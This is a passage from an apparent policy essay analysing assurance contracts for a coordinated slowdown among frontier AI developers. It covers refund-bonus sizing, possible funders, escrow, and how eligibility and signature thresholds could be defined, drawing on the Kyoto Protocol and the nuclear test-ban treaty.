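In one of the paper's illustrations, which falls in the intermediate range, pacing together makes each company about 16 percent more valuable than racing does. If the hazard were a third as high, pacing together would make each about 8 percent less valuable. An assurance contract could help most in the intermediate range, because companies there face a form of the assurance problem.

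*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that would hit every company equally doesn't affect any company's decision, so the fear of being overtaken dominates. This describes a company that expects the race to continue whatever it does well enough, but not a company whose signature would activate a pledge, because that signature changes how likely the catastrophe is.

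Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected a coordinated slowdown. He says every lab already has the incentive to develop its models at a safe pace and faces "significant liability" if those models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also expects demand to push companies toward safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). His example is Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months to make it safe. He wrote that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

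If Zuckerberg is right, a pledge would add delay and little safety, so Meta's joint gain would be negative. But the Muse example is weaker than it looks. A company that releases an unsafe product bears much of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. It bears a much smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe that also ruins its rivals and the public, which is partly why Gan's labs race. Holding back a product also doesn't require a company to stop training more capable models. A company that expected to profit from its rivals' restraint would have reason to make the same arguments whether or not it believed them.

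In Gan's model, if two of the three labs follow the common rule and the third picks its own best speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to below 20 percent, partly because the third lab no longer has a rival close behind and slows down too. Forlini describes Meta as the weakest link, whose refusal could effectively mean no slowdown at all, but the model doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The model's result assumes that each lab creates a third of the danger, and the outcome would be worse if the lab that stayed out was unusually careless.

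A company that is certain to refuse can make it easier for the others to agree. In the five-developer example, if everyone knows that one company won't sign, the other four must all sign to reach the threshold. None of them can then get the $40 billion, so each should sign as long as its joint gain is still positive with one rival outside the pledge. Under a unanimity rule, that one refusal would defeat the pledge unless the organizer had left the company out of the eligible group. A second refusal would also defeat the pledge that needs four signatures.

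## How large a refund bonus would have to be, and who could pay it

How large a refund bonus must be depends mainly on the threshold. If every developer would gain from the pledge and all of them must sign, the bonus only has to cover what a developer would lose by signing a pledge that fails, even for companies worth more than $1 trillion each. If some can stay out while the others slow down, the bonus may have to be many times larger.

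### The bonus under each rule

Under a unanimity rule, a developer with a positive joint gain (a) does best by signing, whatever the others do, as long as the bonus (F) is greater than what it loses by signing if the pledge fails (c). In the dike example, that loss was the walk to the town hall.

For an AI company, it could be much larger. Anthropic closed its first day of public trading, November 19, 2026, at $97 a share, which valued it at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). OpenAI reportedly raised money at a similar valuation that month (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). If a failed signature cost either company 0.1 percent of its value, an invented figure, c would be about $1.3 billion and a bonus of $1.5 billion would be enough. The funder could owe at most four bonuses,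 or $6 billion, because a fifth signature would activate the pledge.

Nobody could measure such a loss afterward. Anthropic's shares opened that day at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed 13 percent lower. On Bhuiyan's figure, the fall was worth about $190 billion, and it had nothing to do with a pledge. A drop of 0.1 percent would be impossible to distinguish from swings of that size, so the contract would have to name a fixed bonus instead of promising to cover signatories' losses.

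With a lower threshold, a developer also has to give up its chance of staying outside an active pledge. Rearranging the signing condition gives the smallest bonus that would persuade it:

*F ≥ c + [p₀(w − a) − (p₁ − p₀)a] / (1 − p₁)*

Suppose the pledge has a 70 percent chance of activating with the company's signature (p₁) and a 40 percent chance without it (p₀). If it activates, the company gains $10 billion as a signatory or $40 billion as a non-signatory (w). In the 40 percent of cases where the pledge would activate anyway, staying out is worth $30 billion more than signing, which averages $12 billion across all cases. In another 30 percent, the pledge activates only if the company signs, and signing earns it $10 billion, which averages $3 billion. Together, these effects make signing worth $9 billion less than staying out, on average. The funder pays the bonus only in the remaining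 30 percent of cases, where the pledge fails even though the company signed, so the bonus has to be $9 billion divided by 0.3, or $30 billion, plus c.

That is more than four months of revenue for Anthropic and about seven months for OpenAI. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of September.

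A more pessimistic company would need a much smaller bonus. If it put the two chances at 40 and 10 percent, its signature would still add 30 percentage points, but the average advantage of staying out would fall to $3 billion, equal to the value of its signature. The bonus would then only have to match c.

### What the funder might pay

A bonus changes the chances in that calculation because it changes what every company does. In the earlier example, five identical developers sign at random, four signatures are enough, and signing costs nothing if the pledge fails. Suppose the funder offers $10 billion. A company that signs gets $10 billion whether the pledge activates or fails. A company that stays out gets $40 billion if all four others sign, and otherwise nothing. If q is the probability that each company signs, the two choices are equally good when 40q⁴ = 10, so q is about 0.71.

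The chance of activation rises from 29 to 54 percent. If the pledge fails, the funder pays up to three signatories, and its average payout is about $12 billion. The same calculation gives the results for other bonuses, in billions of dollars:

| Bonus per signatory | Chance each company signs | Chance of activation | Average payout | Largest payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
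| 1 | 60% | 35% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 6.8 | 15 |
| 10 | 71% | 54% | 12 | 30 |
| 20 | 75% | 63% | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 77% | 68% | 26 | 90 |

The first $1 billion of bonus raises the pledge's chance of success more per dollar than later increases do. Even with a bonus of $30 billion per signatory, the pledge fails almost a third of the time. If signing a pledge that then failed cost a signatory $1 billion, every bonus in the table would have to be $1 billion larger to have the same effect.

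With a $10 billion bonus, the five companies together gain about $29 billion more on average than they would without one. The funder supplies $12 billion of that, and the other $17 billion comes from the better chance of an active pledge. The total gain is larger than the funder's cost, but the funder receives none of it, so paying the bonus makes sense only for somebody who benefits from AI safety in some other way.

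### Developers that would lose from success

Suppose again that all five companies must sign, but one of them would lose $5 billion if the pledge activated. Once the other four have signed, that company loses $5 billion by signing and nothing by refusing. A larger refund bonus wouldn't change this, because the funder pays only if the pledge fails, and the company's signature would make it succeed. The four willing companies still sign, so with a bonus of $1.5 billion each, the funder pays $6 billion and the pledge doesn't activate.

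If two of the five companies oppose the pledge, one refuses to sign, and the other can then safely sign and collect the bonus. An observer who sees four signatures out of five might conclude that the pledge nearly succeeded.

Only a payment made when the pledge activates can persuade a company like this to sign. If the funder promised it slightly more than $5 billion on activation, the company would gain overall from the pledge, and signing would again be the better choice for all five companies. The funder would have to spread the payment over the life of the pledge, because otherwise the company could take the money and leave.

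It is hard to know whom to pay, though, because any developer could say that it expects to lose, and paying $5 billion to each of the five would cost $25 billion. If Zuckerberg is right that labs already have enough reason to be careful, paying Meta to sign would add too little safety to be worthwhile.

Payments on success can also attract companies that would gain from the pledge but would gain more by staying out. In the example with four signatures out of five, paying each signatory an extra $5.1 billion if the pledge activates has the same effect as a $10 billion refund bonus. The pledge activates 54 percent of the time, and the average cost is again about $12 billion. Tabarrok found a similar trade-off between the bonus and the price. In one case with 101 people, raising the price by a dollar has no effect on who signs if the bonus rises by about $1.17.

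Under a unanimity rule that benefits everyone, a refund bonus is far cheaper than a payment on success, because in theory all the companies sign and the funder pays nothing. A payment on success also gives a company no added reason to sign if it expects the others to refuse. A funder might still prefer to pay on success, since it would then get an active pledge for its money.

Developers could finance such payments out of later profits. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, proposed a Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise to share any profits above a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1 percent. A similar promise could reduce what a laggard risks by pledging, since it would receive part of the winner's profits even if it lost the race. But 1 percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, many times what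 Anthropic or OpenAI now earns, so a clause with that threshold would pay nothing during the years when a pledge most needed support.

### Betting on failure

Too large a refund bonus could lead signatories to pay someone else to refuse, as in the ten-person example with a $30 bonus. Under the unanimity rule, if five developers would each gain $10 billion from success, the group would gain $50 billion. If one developer refuses, the other four collect bonuses, which total more than $50 billion once each bonus is above $12.5 billion.

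The bonus also has a limit under the lower threshold. When four companies sign and one stays out, the group gains $80 billion in total. If only three sign, the pledge fails and they collect three bonuses, which total more than $80 billion if each is above about $26.7 billion. The $30 billion bonus from the formula is therefore large enough to make a staged failure worthwhile.

A contract could cancel the bonus for any company that pays another to refuse. This would be hard to enforce because AI companies already have large dealings with each other. For example, Google was among the main investors lined up for Anthropic's share sale, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026). Two companies with such ties could hide a payment in the price of computing services.

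The last company to decide can also press the funder for more money. Once four of five companies have signed for a bonus of $1.5 billion each, the funder owes $6 billion unless the fifth signs, so it would save money by paying the fifth any amount below $6 billion to sign. A company that foresees this has a reason to hold out even if it likes the pledge. The funder can protect itself by committing in the contract to offer every signatory the same terms and nothing more.

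Outsiders might also bet on the result. Kalshi, an exchange for trading on the outcome of events, has drawn up terms for a contract called *AIPAUSE*, which relies on announcements by xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and on reporting by *The New York Times*. A market on whether a pledge will activate could help a funder. The price would indicate how likely the funder was to have to pay, and the funder could offset part of its risk by betting that the pledge will fail. But an executive who knew the company was about to refuse could make the same bet, and a company could profit from its own refusal.

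Some crowdfunding designs turn the bonus into a bet of this kind. Chandra and colleagues describe one in which each contributor receives securities that pay a fixed amount if the project doesn't get its funding. A prediction market sets the price of the securities so that early contributors do better. Contributors in effect hold a bet that the project will fail, but they can get it only by helping to fund the project. They should still want the project to succeed as long as its success is worth more to them than the bet's payout.

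### Governments

The public would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, so governments have the strongest reason to pay. They can also afford it, since a $30 billion payout would be 1.5 percent of the roughly $2 trillion US budget deficit that Quartz mentions. A government guarantee would also be more credible than most private ones, provided the legislature had approved the money. US agencies can't promise funds that Congress has not made available.

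In 2026, American politicians were discussing how much AI companies should give the public. OpenAI floated giving the US government a 5 percent stake and proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same share, according to Tom's Hardware. The shares would go into a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the companies to hand over half their stock. David Sacks called government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

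With a refund bonus, the government would instead owe billions to some of the richest companies in the world just after the industry had failed to agree on a safety measure, which would be awkward. Supporters could answer that only companies that were willing to act would receive the money, and that a well-designed bonus may never have to be paid. They could defend a $6 billion guarantee under a unanimity rule more easily than an offer with an average cost of $12 billion.

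Taxpayers might also ask why the government should pay for something it can require. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, argues that the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. A bonus makes more sense where a government can't give orders, for instance to a foreign developer, or while a law is stalled in the legislature. The prospect of a law could also help a voluntary pledge, because a developer gains less from staying out if it will soon have to slow down anyway.

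Public ownership would supply money for a bonus but would create a conflict of interest. At recent valuations, 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic together is worth about $128 billion, far more than any payout in the table up to $30 billion per signatory. But the government would profit from fast growth at the companies it was trying to slow. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that an ownership stake makes a government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public interest. The US government already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Fortune (2026) cites.

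The government probably could not take the shares without paying for them, either. The Cato Institute (2026) endorses the legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that forcing companies to surrender half their stock would probably violate the constitutional ban on taking private property without just compensation. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if investors lose interest in the companies. A government that owned the developers could order them to slow down without offering a bonus. Anthropic's share sale in November, which raised a record $81.3 billion, suggests that investors have not lost interest.

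### Rewards other than cash

A government could also favor signatories when it buys AI services. In the earlier calculation, signing was worth $9 billion less on average than staying out. A preference that brought each signatory $9 billion in extra profit, whether or not the pledge activated, would close that gap. It would also make staying out less attractive, because outsiders would be at a disadvantage when competing for government work. The government might buy worse or more expensive systems as a result, but this cost would be less visible. Quartz reports that critics say public stakes in companies distort competition and reward political connections, and they could say the same of a procurement preference.

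Every developer would want access to computing power, but offering it as a refund bonus could defeat the bonus's purpose. The funder would provide it only after a pledge had failed, and the signatories could use it to train stronger models faster. Cash has the same drawback, since developers can spend it on chips.

The funder could limit the computing power to safety research. AI Futures Project proposes a rule that could help, requiring companies to publish the results, and most of the code, from a set share of their computing power. A company would gain little from using that share to get ahead, because its competitors could copy whatever it learned. For the same reason, computing power with these conditions would be worth less to a signatory than its market price, so the funder would need to offer more of it.

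### Philanthropists and insurers

A philanthropy could pay for a small bonus. If a unanimity contract failed, at most four companies would have signed it, so $100 million would be enough to offer each signer $25 million. That would cover the lawyers and the executives' time, but only about a fiftieth of the loss from a 0.1 percent fall in a company's value. If the chance of failure were 10 percent, the offer would cost the donor at most $10 million on average, and if the contract succeeded, the donor could spend the full $100 million on something else. The money would be well spent only if companies worry more about wasted effort than about investors.

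Donors with much more money may not be independent. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, for example, held about a quarter of the company's shares after the October 2025 reorganization. If it funded the bonus, rivals would suspect that the terms favored OpenAI.

An insurer could take over part of the risk, as insurers already do for promotions such as a prize for a fan who sinks a basketball shot from half court. But insurance would do little to make a $10 billion bonus affordable, because the insurer would charge more than it expected to pay. With four signatures needed, it would expect to pay $12 billion out of a maximum of $30 billion, so the premium would be more than 40 percent of the coverage.

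If the pledge required all five companies to sign, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of signing, it would fail about 23 percent of the time. Promising each signer a $1.5 billion bonus if the pledge failed would then cost about $1.3 billion on average. The maximum would be $6 billion, if four companies signed and one did not.

But the insurer would have almost nothing to base those probabilities on. In the largest crowdfunding test, organizers had to pay bonuses in at least a third of campaigns, but those campaigns involved students raising $6. The companies also control the result. Unlike a basketball fan, who can't earn more by missing, a group of developers might earn more by arranging a failure, so an insurer would probably insist on a small bonus.

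### Chip and cloud suppliers

The companies that sell chips and computing services to AI developers have plenty of money, but a slowdown could cost them a lot of it. OpenAI alone had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, according to a July report that Deutscher cites. If a pledge delayed a tenth of that spending, suppliers would wait for over $66 billion. A supplier that funded the bonus might therefore be happy to see the pledge fail. It could win praise for a generous offer while insisting on terms it knew one developer would refuse.

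Many suppliers also own shares in their customers. Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among the main investors in Anthropic's offering, Dina reported. Nvidia and Amazon took part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI at least four times. These shares give suppliers some reason to want developers to avoid a catastrophe. Part of any bonus would also return to the supplier that funded it through the value of its shares. Google's position is the most complicated, because it sells computing services, invests in Anthropic and would itself be invited to sign as the owner of DeepMind.

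A pledge could be written to reduce both suppliers' losses and the bonus needed. In one option from AI Futures Project, developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. Chips would stay in use and developers would keep earning revenue, although progress toward stronger models would slow. If terms like these raised each signatory's joint gain from $10 billion to about $15 billion without making it more profitable to stay out, they would raise the chance of activation as much as a $10 billion refund bonus and would not need a funder.

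### The developers' own money

Developers could fund the bonus themselves, but signatories can't pay it to each other. If four companies each pay in $1.5 billion and take out a $1.5 billion bonus, none of them gains anything. The money has to come from the companies that refuse to sign, so those companies must have paid it in before deciding whether to sign.

Suppose each of five developers deposits $6 billion at the start. If all five sign, each gets its deposit back. If one refuses, it forfeits its deposit, and the four signatories get their own deposits back plus $1.5 billion each. If two refuse, the three signatories get their deposits back plus $4 billion each. If nobody signs, everyone gets a refund. Signing is even more attractive here than with an outside funder, because a developer that refuses when others sign loses its deposit.

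A developer that expected to lose $5 billion from the pledge would sign if refusing meant losing $6 billion, but it would foresee this and decline to make a deposit. The scheme therefore moves the difficult decision from signing to depositing, when the organizer can still return everyone's money if any company stays away. This is still useful, because making a deposit doesn't slow anyone down and the other companies find out early who is unwilling. A deposit that a company forfeits by leaving an active pledge serves a different purpose.

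The same deposit would burden some developers more than others. Six billion dollars is about 7 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, but more than half of the $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November. Fortune reported that xAI had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion from operations. However, its parent SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026. Deposits proportional to each company's value would be fairer, but the signatories would then receive less if a small company refused.

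### Keeping the promise believable

Developers would want proof that any funder could pay. The funder could provide it by putting the money in escrow, where an independent party such as a bank holds it and releases it under conditions set in advance. The funder would have to deposit the largest possible payout, not just the average, so the $10 billion bonus would require $30 billion. The bank could keep the deposit in short-term government bonds, which would earn interest while companies decided. A bank could also guarantee the payment for a fee.

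The offer should be irrevocable until the closing date. If the funder could withdraw it when signatures came in slowly, which is when the bonus would most likely be owed, developers would disregard the offer.

Somebody must also certify whether the threshold was met, and that person shouldn't depend on any company with money at stake. Karpf raises a similar concern about the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators' salaries, he expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Counting signatures takes much less judgment than evaluating AI safety, so this problem is easier to solve for the bonus than for the pledge.

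The amount may be outdated by the closing date. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to almost $4.6 billion and reached $11.5 billion in a single later quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). At that rate, a bonus that covered the cost of a failed signature in January could be far too small by summer. The contract could tie the bonus to the companies' valuations, but then the funder wouldn't know how much to put in escrow. A short signing period would avoid most of the problem.

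## Who counts toward the threshold

In September 2026, five state lawmakers called on "all frontier AI laboratories" to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with outsiders checking each company's compliance. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), does not specify which laboratories this covers, although laws that some of the lawmakers had sponsored in California and New York define the term. An assurance contract has to specify both who is eligible to sign and how signatures count toward the threshold. For example, its drafters would have to decide whether to invite Meta and, separately, whether Meta's refusal would block the pledge.

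### A list of names

The simplest way to define the eligible group is to name its members. The White House accord of September 2026 had six signatories (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They included Nvidia but not Amazon or any Chinese company. On December 1, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. A pledge that used the accord's signatories as its eligible group would have been out of date after two months.

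One large advantage of a list is that every company knows exactly whose signatures count. Without knowing that, a developer can't estimate the chance that everyone else will sign. But whoever writes the list has a lot of power. A company left off gets the outsider's gain without having to refuse to sign, and its rivals will ask why it was left off.

### Compute and revenue

The organizer can use a test to decide which developers count, rather than choosing them by name. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based on computing spending, but lawmakers later amended it to follow California's approach. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries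 "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level.

Whether some strong developers count could depend on which of the two thresholds is used. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) in use at any moment, times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, a hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. Many recent models have far more parameters than they use at once, so a developer with few chips can build a good model and stay under the higher threshold. US export controls give Chinese developers a particular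 reason to work this way.

Fixed cutoffs also become outdated as models improve. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed restricting any general-purpose model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ training operations, or capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship from 2023. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer's model has three trillion parameters, so it qualifies on size alone. Many companies well behind the frontier would now qualify too, because exceeding GPT-4 is no longer unusual. That breadth may suit a ban, but in a contract that counts signatures, each additional company is another that could refuse to sign.

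Revenue works badly because it can leave out a company that already makes highly capable models. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI, had only $105 million of revenue in 2025. Yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models. The company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace it would first pass $500 million in 2028, and a test based on the previous year's revenue would first count it in 2029, though investors already valued it at $65 billion in July 2026.

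Lawmakers use revenue to spare small companies from paperwork. That is not a reason to leave a low-revenue company with a dangerous model out of a pledge against catastrophic risk. Revenue is also a poor measure of a rich company's AI work, since Alibaba and Xiaomi would pass a revenue test because of their online shopping and phone businesses.

### Measured capability

The most direct test is how good a developer's models are. A contract could count every developer whose best model is within, say, six months of the frontier, but researchers measure that distance in different ways and get very different answers.

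In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 separate benchmarks and distinguished those with public questions from those with private ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese developer, on nine benchmarks in 2026.

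| Source | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 |
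| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | 8 |

Open models look weaker on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If a company's eligibility depends on a benchmark result, the contract should therefore use private tests.

The choice of index also matters. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used because it keeps a common scale over time, put the model two months behind when its weights came out on November 4.

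Whether a company counts also depends on which abilities are tested. Kimi K3, the model's predecessor, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it gained full control of its target in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20. Moonshot might not have counted in July if the pledge is mainly about cyberattacks. If the pledge is about AI that speeds up AI research, nobody has published a comparison that would show whether Moonshot counted.

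A company can also exceed a limit expressed in months without any change to its model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, so under a 90-day limit Moonshot would have become ineligible by the second date. Amazon's Ergo was already 175 days behind when it was released, so under a 180-day limit Amazon would count for less than a week.

All of these figures come from public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that kept its best model internal could look less advanced than it is, and so stay out of a pledge meant for it. Outside evaluators could catch this, but only at companies that give them access to internal models.

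The best compromise is probably to use a test to make a fixed list of the companies that count. The organizer could choose a date, have an independent body measure each company's capability and compute, publish the names of those that qualify, and leave the list unchanged until signing closes. Companies near the cutoff would still argue, but only about that one result.

### Subsidiaries, newcomers and companies that fall behind

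Each corporate group should get one signature, given by the parent on behalf of every company it controls. Otherwise a group could sign through one subsidiary and train its next model in another.

A pledge also needs to define "control." Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that Anthropic refuses its services to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in restricted regions such as China. A pledge could use the same majority-ownership rule, but that would miss a joint venture with two equal owners, or a parent that appoints the board while holding a minority of the shares. If any large shareholding counted as control, however, Google's stake in Anthropic might make the two competitors count as one party.

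Suppose four of five companies must sign, and a sixth reaches the frontier before the closing date. If the threshold stays at four, two companies can now stay out instead of one. If the threshold is 80 percent of eligible companies, it rises to five signatures, and companies that have already signed may have to wait for one they had never considered. Freezing the list of companies that count toward the threshold avoids both problems. The newcomer can still sign and be bound along with the others, but its signature wouldn't count toward the threshold.

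Newcomers may also start from a model that somebody else has published. If a pledge counts only a company's own compute, the company could download a strong model, improve it using little compute and stay below the threshold. Counting the original training as well would make every start-up that adapts a model such as Kimi for its customers a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines set a rule between these two, generally making a company responsible for a modified model if the changes used more than a third of the original's training compute.

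Companies that fall below the capability cutoff after signing should stay in the pledge. A signatory that slows down as promised will fall behind the frontier if an outsider keeps advancing, and a capability test repeated every few months would then release it because it had kept its word. The contract can still be fair to a company that has stopped competing at the frontier, since a duty that applies only to training very capable models would not restrict its work.

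### Adding up the signatures

Once the list is fixed, the contract can count the companies that sign, weight each signature by the company's size, require particular companies to sign, or combine these rules. In a hypothetical group of five developers, A has 35 percent of the group's total computing power, B has 25, C has 20, D has 12 and E has 8.

| Rule | Smallest group that activates the pledge | Who has a veto | Who can stay out of an active pledge |
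|---|---|---|---|
| All five | All five | Everyone | Nobody |
| Any four of five | Any four | Nobody | Any one developer |
| At least 80% of the total | A, B and C | A and B | C, or else D, E or both |
| A plus any three others | A and three others | A | Any one of B, C, D and E |
| Any four that hold at least 80% | A, B and two others | A and B | Any one of C, D and E |

A threshold of four out of five developers has different effects from a threshold of 80 percent of total computing power. Under the first, no single refusal stops the pledge. The four smaller developers could activate it without A, leaving the largest developer free to carry on with 35 percent of the computing power. Under the second, A and B each have a veto, because the others hold only 65 percent without A and 75 percent without B. Three signatures can still be enough, since A, B and C together hold exactly 80 percent.

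In general, a developer has a veto if its share of the total is larger than what the threshold leaves over. An 80 percent threshold leaves 20 percent, so C just misses a veto. If C's share were 21 percent and D's were 11, C would have one too. Estimates of computing power are nowhere near that precise, so a drafter should choose a threshold that leaves a remainder less close to any developer's share.

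The last two columns of the table show the central trade-off between vetoes and free riding. A developer has a veto if the pledge can't activate without it, but then it can't free ride, because there is no active pledge to benefit from if it stays out. Any other developer has no veto but may be tempted to free ride. Every counting rule therefore gives each developer one or the other, and the drafter can only choose which companies have which. Unanimity gives everyone a veto and prevents free riding, while a lower threshold replaces vetoes with opportunities to free ride.

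Weighted rules are useful because they can make that choice separately for different companies. Under the 80 percent rule, the pledge needs both A and B, as it would under unanimity, so a refund bonus can win over both if they would gain from the pledge. Either C alone or D and E together can then complete the total, and each side hopes the other will do it. The companies have less to disagree about with these two options than with the five that exist when any four signatures are enough.

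The veto should go to companies that are likely to want the pledge and whose absence would make it pointless. These conditions can conflict, because the leading company's absence would do the most damage, but that company may lose from a ceiling that lets its rivals catch up. If A is the leader and would lose from the ceiling, any rule that requires A to sign will fail, and a pledge among the other four may be the best one available.

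The double threshold in the last row of the table requires both a number of signatures and a share of the total. With these shares, it has the same effect as requiring A and B by name and asking for two more signatures. Naming A and B is clearer, but it also makes it public that the pledge can't take effect without them, which invites them to ask for better terms. A double threshold gives them the same vetoes through a formula that the organizer could still sensibly reuse after the companies' positions had changed.

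Headcounts are easy to manipulate. Suppose the organizer adds five small, willing companies to the list and requires eight signatures out of ten. The proportion is still 80 percent, but A and B can now both stay out. A threshold based on share of computing power prevents this, because small companies add little to the total.

Capability is less suitable for weighting signatures. On December 3, Anthropic's best public model scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, Moonshot's scored 337 and Amazon's scored 323. If these three companies were the whole group, their shares of the total would be 36, 33 and 31 percent, which is almost the same as counting each signature equally. The scores also can't be meaningfully added together.

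Computing power can be totaled across developers, but they keep much of the information private and rent chips from each other. The contract should attribute rented computing only to the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic when it trains on Google's chips, because the pledge restrains training. An auditor could measure each company's share as of a date before the negotiations began, so that no company could gain a veto by ordering more chips.

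### Kyoto and the nuclear test ban

Governments have used rules like these for decades. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialized countries to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Iceland's ratification met the first condition in May 2002, but the second took until late 2004. The United States had 36 percent of the relevant emissions and Russia had 17. At first neither could block the treaty alone, because the other countries had 64 percent even without the United States. But when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia. Russia delayed. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia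 ratified that autumn, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

One party's refusal can therefore give another a veto. Under a threshold of 65 percent, none of the five developers has a veto at the start. But if A refuses, the other four hold exactly 65 percent, so all of them must join to meet the threshold. Each can then hold out for a concession, as Russia did.

The Kyoto Protocol also shows that a pact can meet its threshold and still leave much of the problem uncovered. Its emissions threshold counted only industrialized countries, and China had no duty to cut emissions. By most estimates, China became the world's largest emitter within about two years of the treaty taking effect.

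The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names the states that count toward its threshold, and it can't take effect until all 44 have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and listed them in an annex. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

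Nearly every other country has ratified, but each of the 44 has a veto, and the treaty gives the others no way to waive it. India objected to the rule during the negotiations because it made India's consent a condition without India's agreement. An AI pledge that froze its list and required everyone on it to sign could get stuck in the same way. A closing date would at least let the organizer try again with a different list.

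A low threshold doesn't guarantee that an agreement will do much, though. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions, but counted emissions worldwide, and it took effect in less than a year. Countries could join quickly in part because each one set its own target. Developers would probably also be quick to sign a pledge that let them set their own targets.

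### With or without China

The hardest question about eligibility is whether a pledge can begin among companies in democracies or has to include Chinese developers from the start. Anthropic has leaned both ways. Its June 2026 essay, as quoted by Felstead, described a credible pause as one among labs "in multiple countries", which would be hard to achieve at the frontier today without China. Amodei's September plan instead left agreements with authoritarian states to governments. In November, Amodei again supported talks with China and welcomed a new bilateral hotline for reporting AI incidents, but insisted on keeping chip export controls.

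There are practical reasons to start without China. American companies have the strongest public models, already deal with the same government, and are easier for outsiders to check. Requiring Chinese signatures would give Chinese companies a veto while, according to the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the United States and China "keep racing" despite their concerns.

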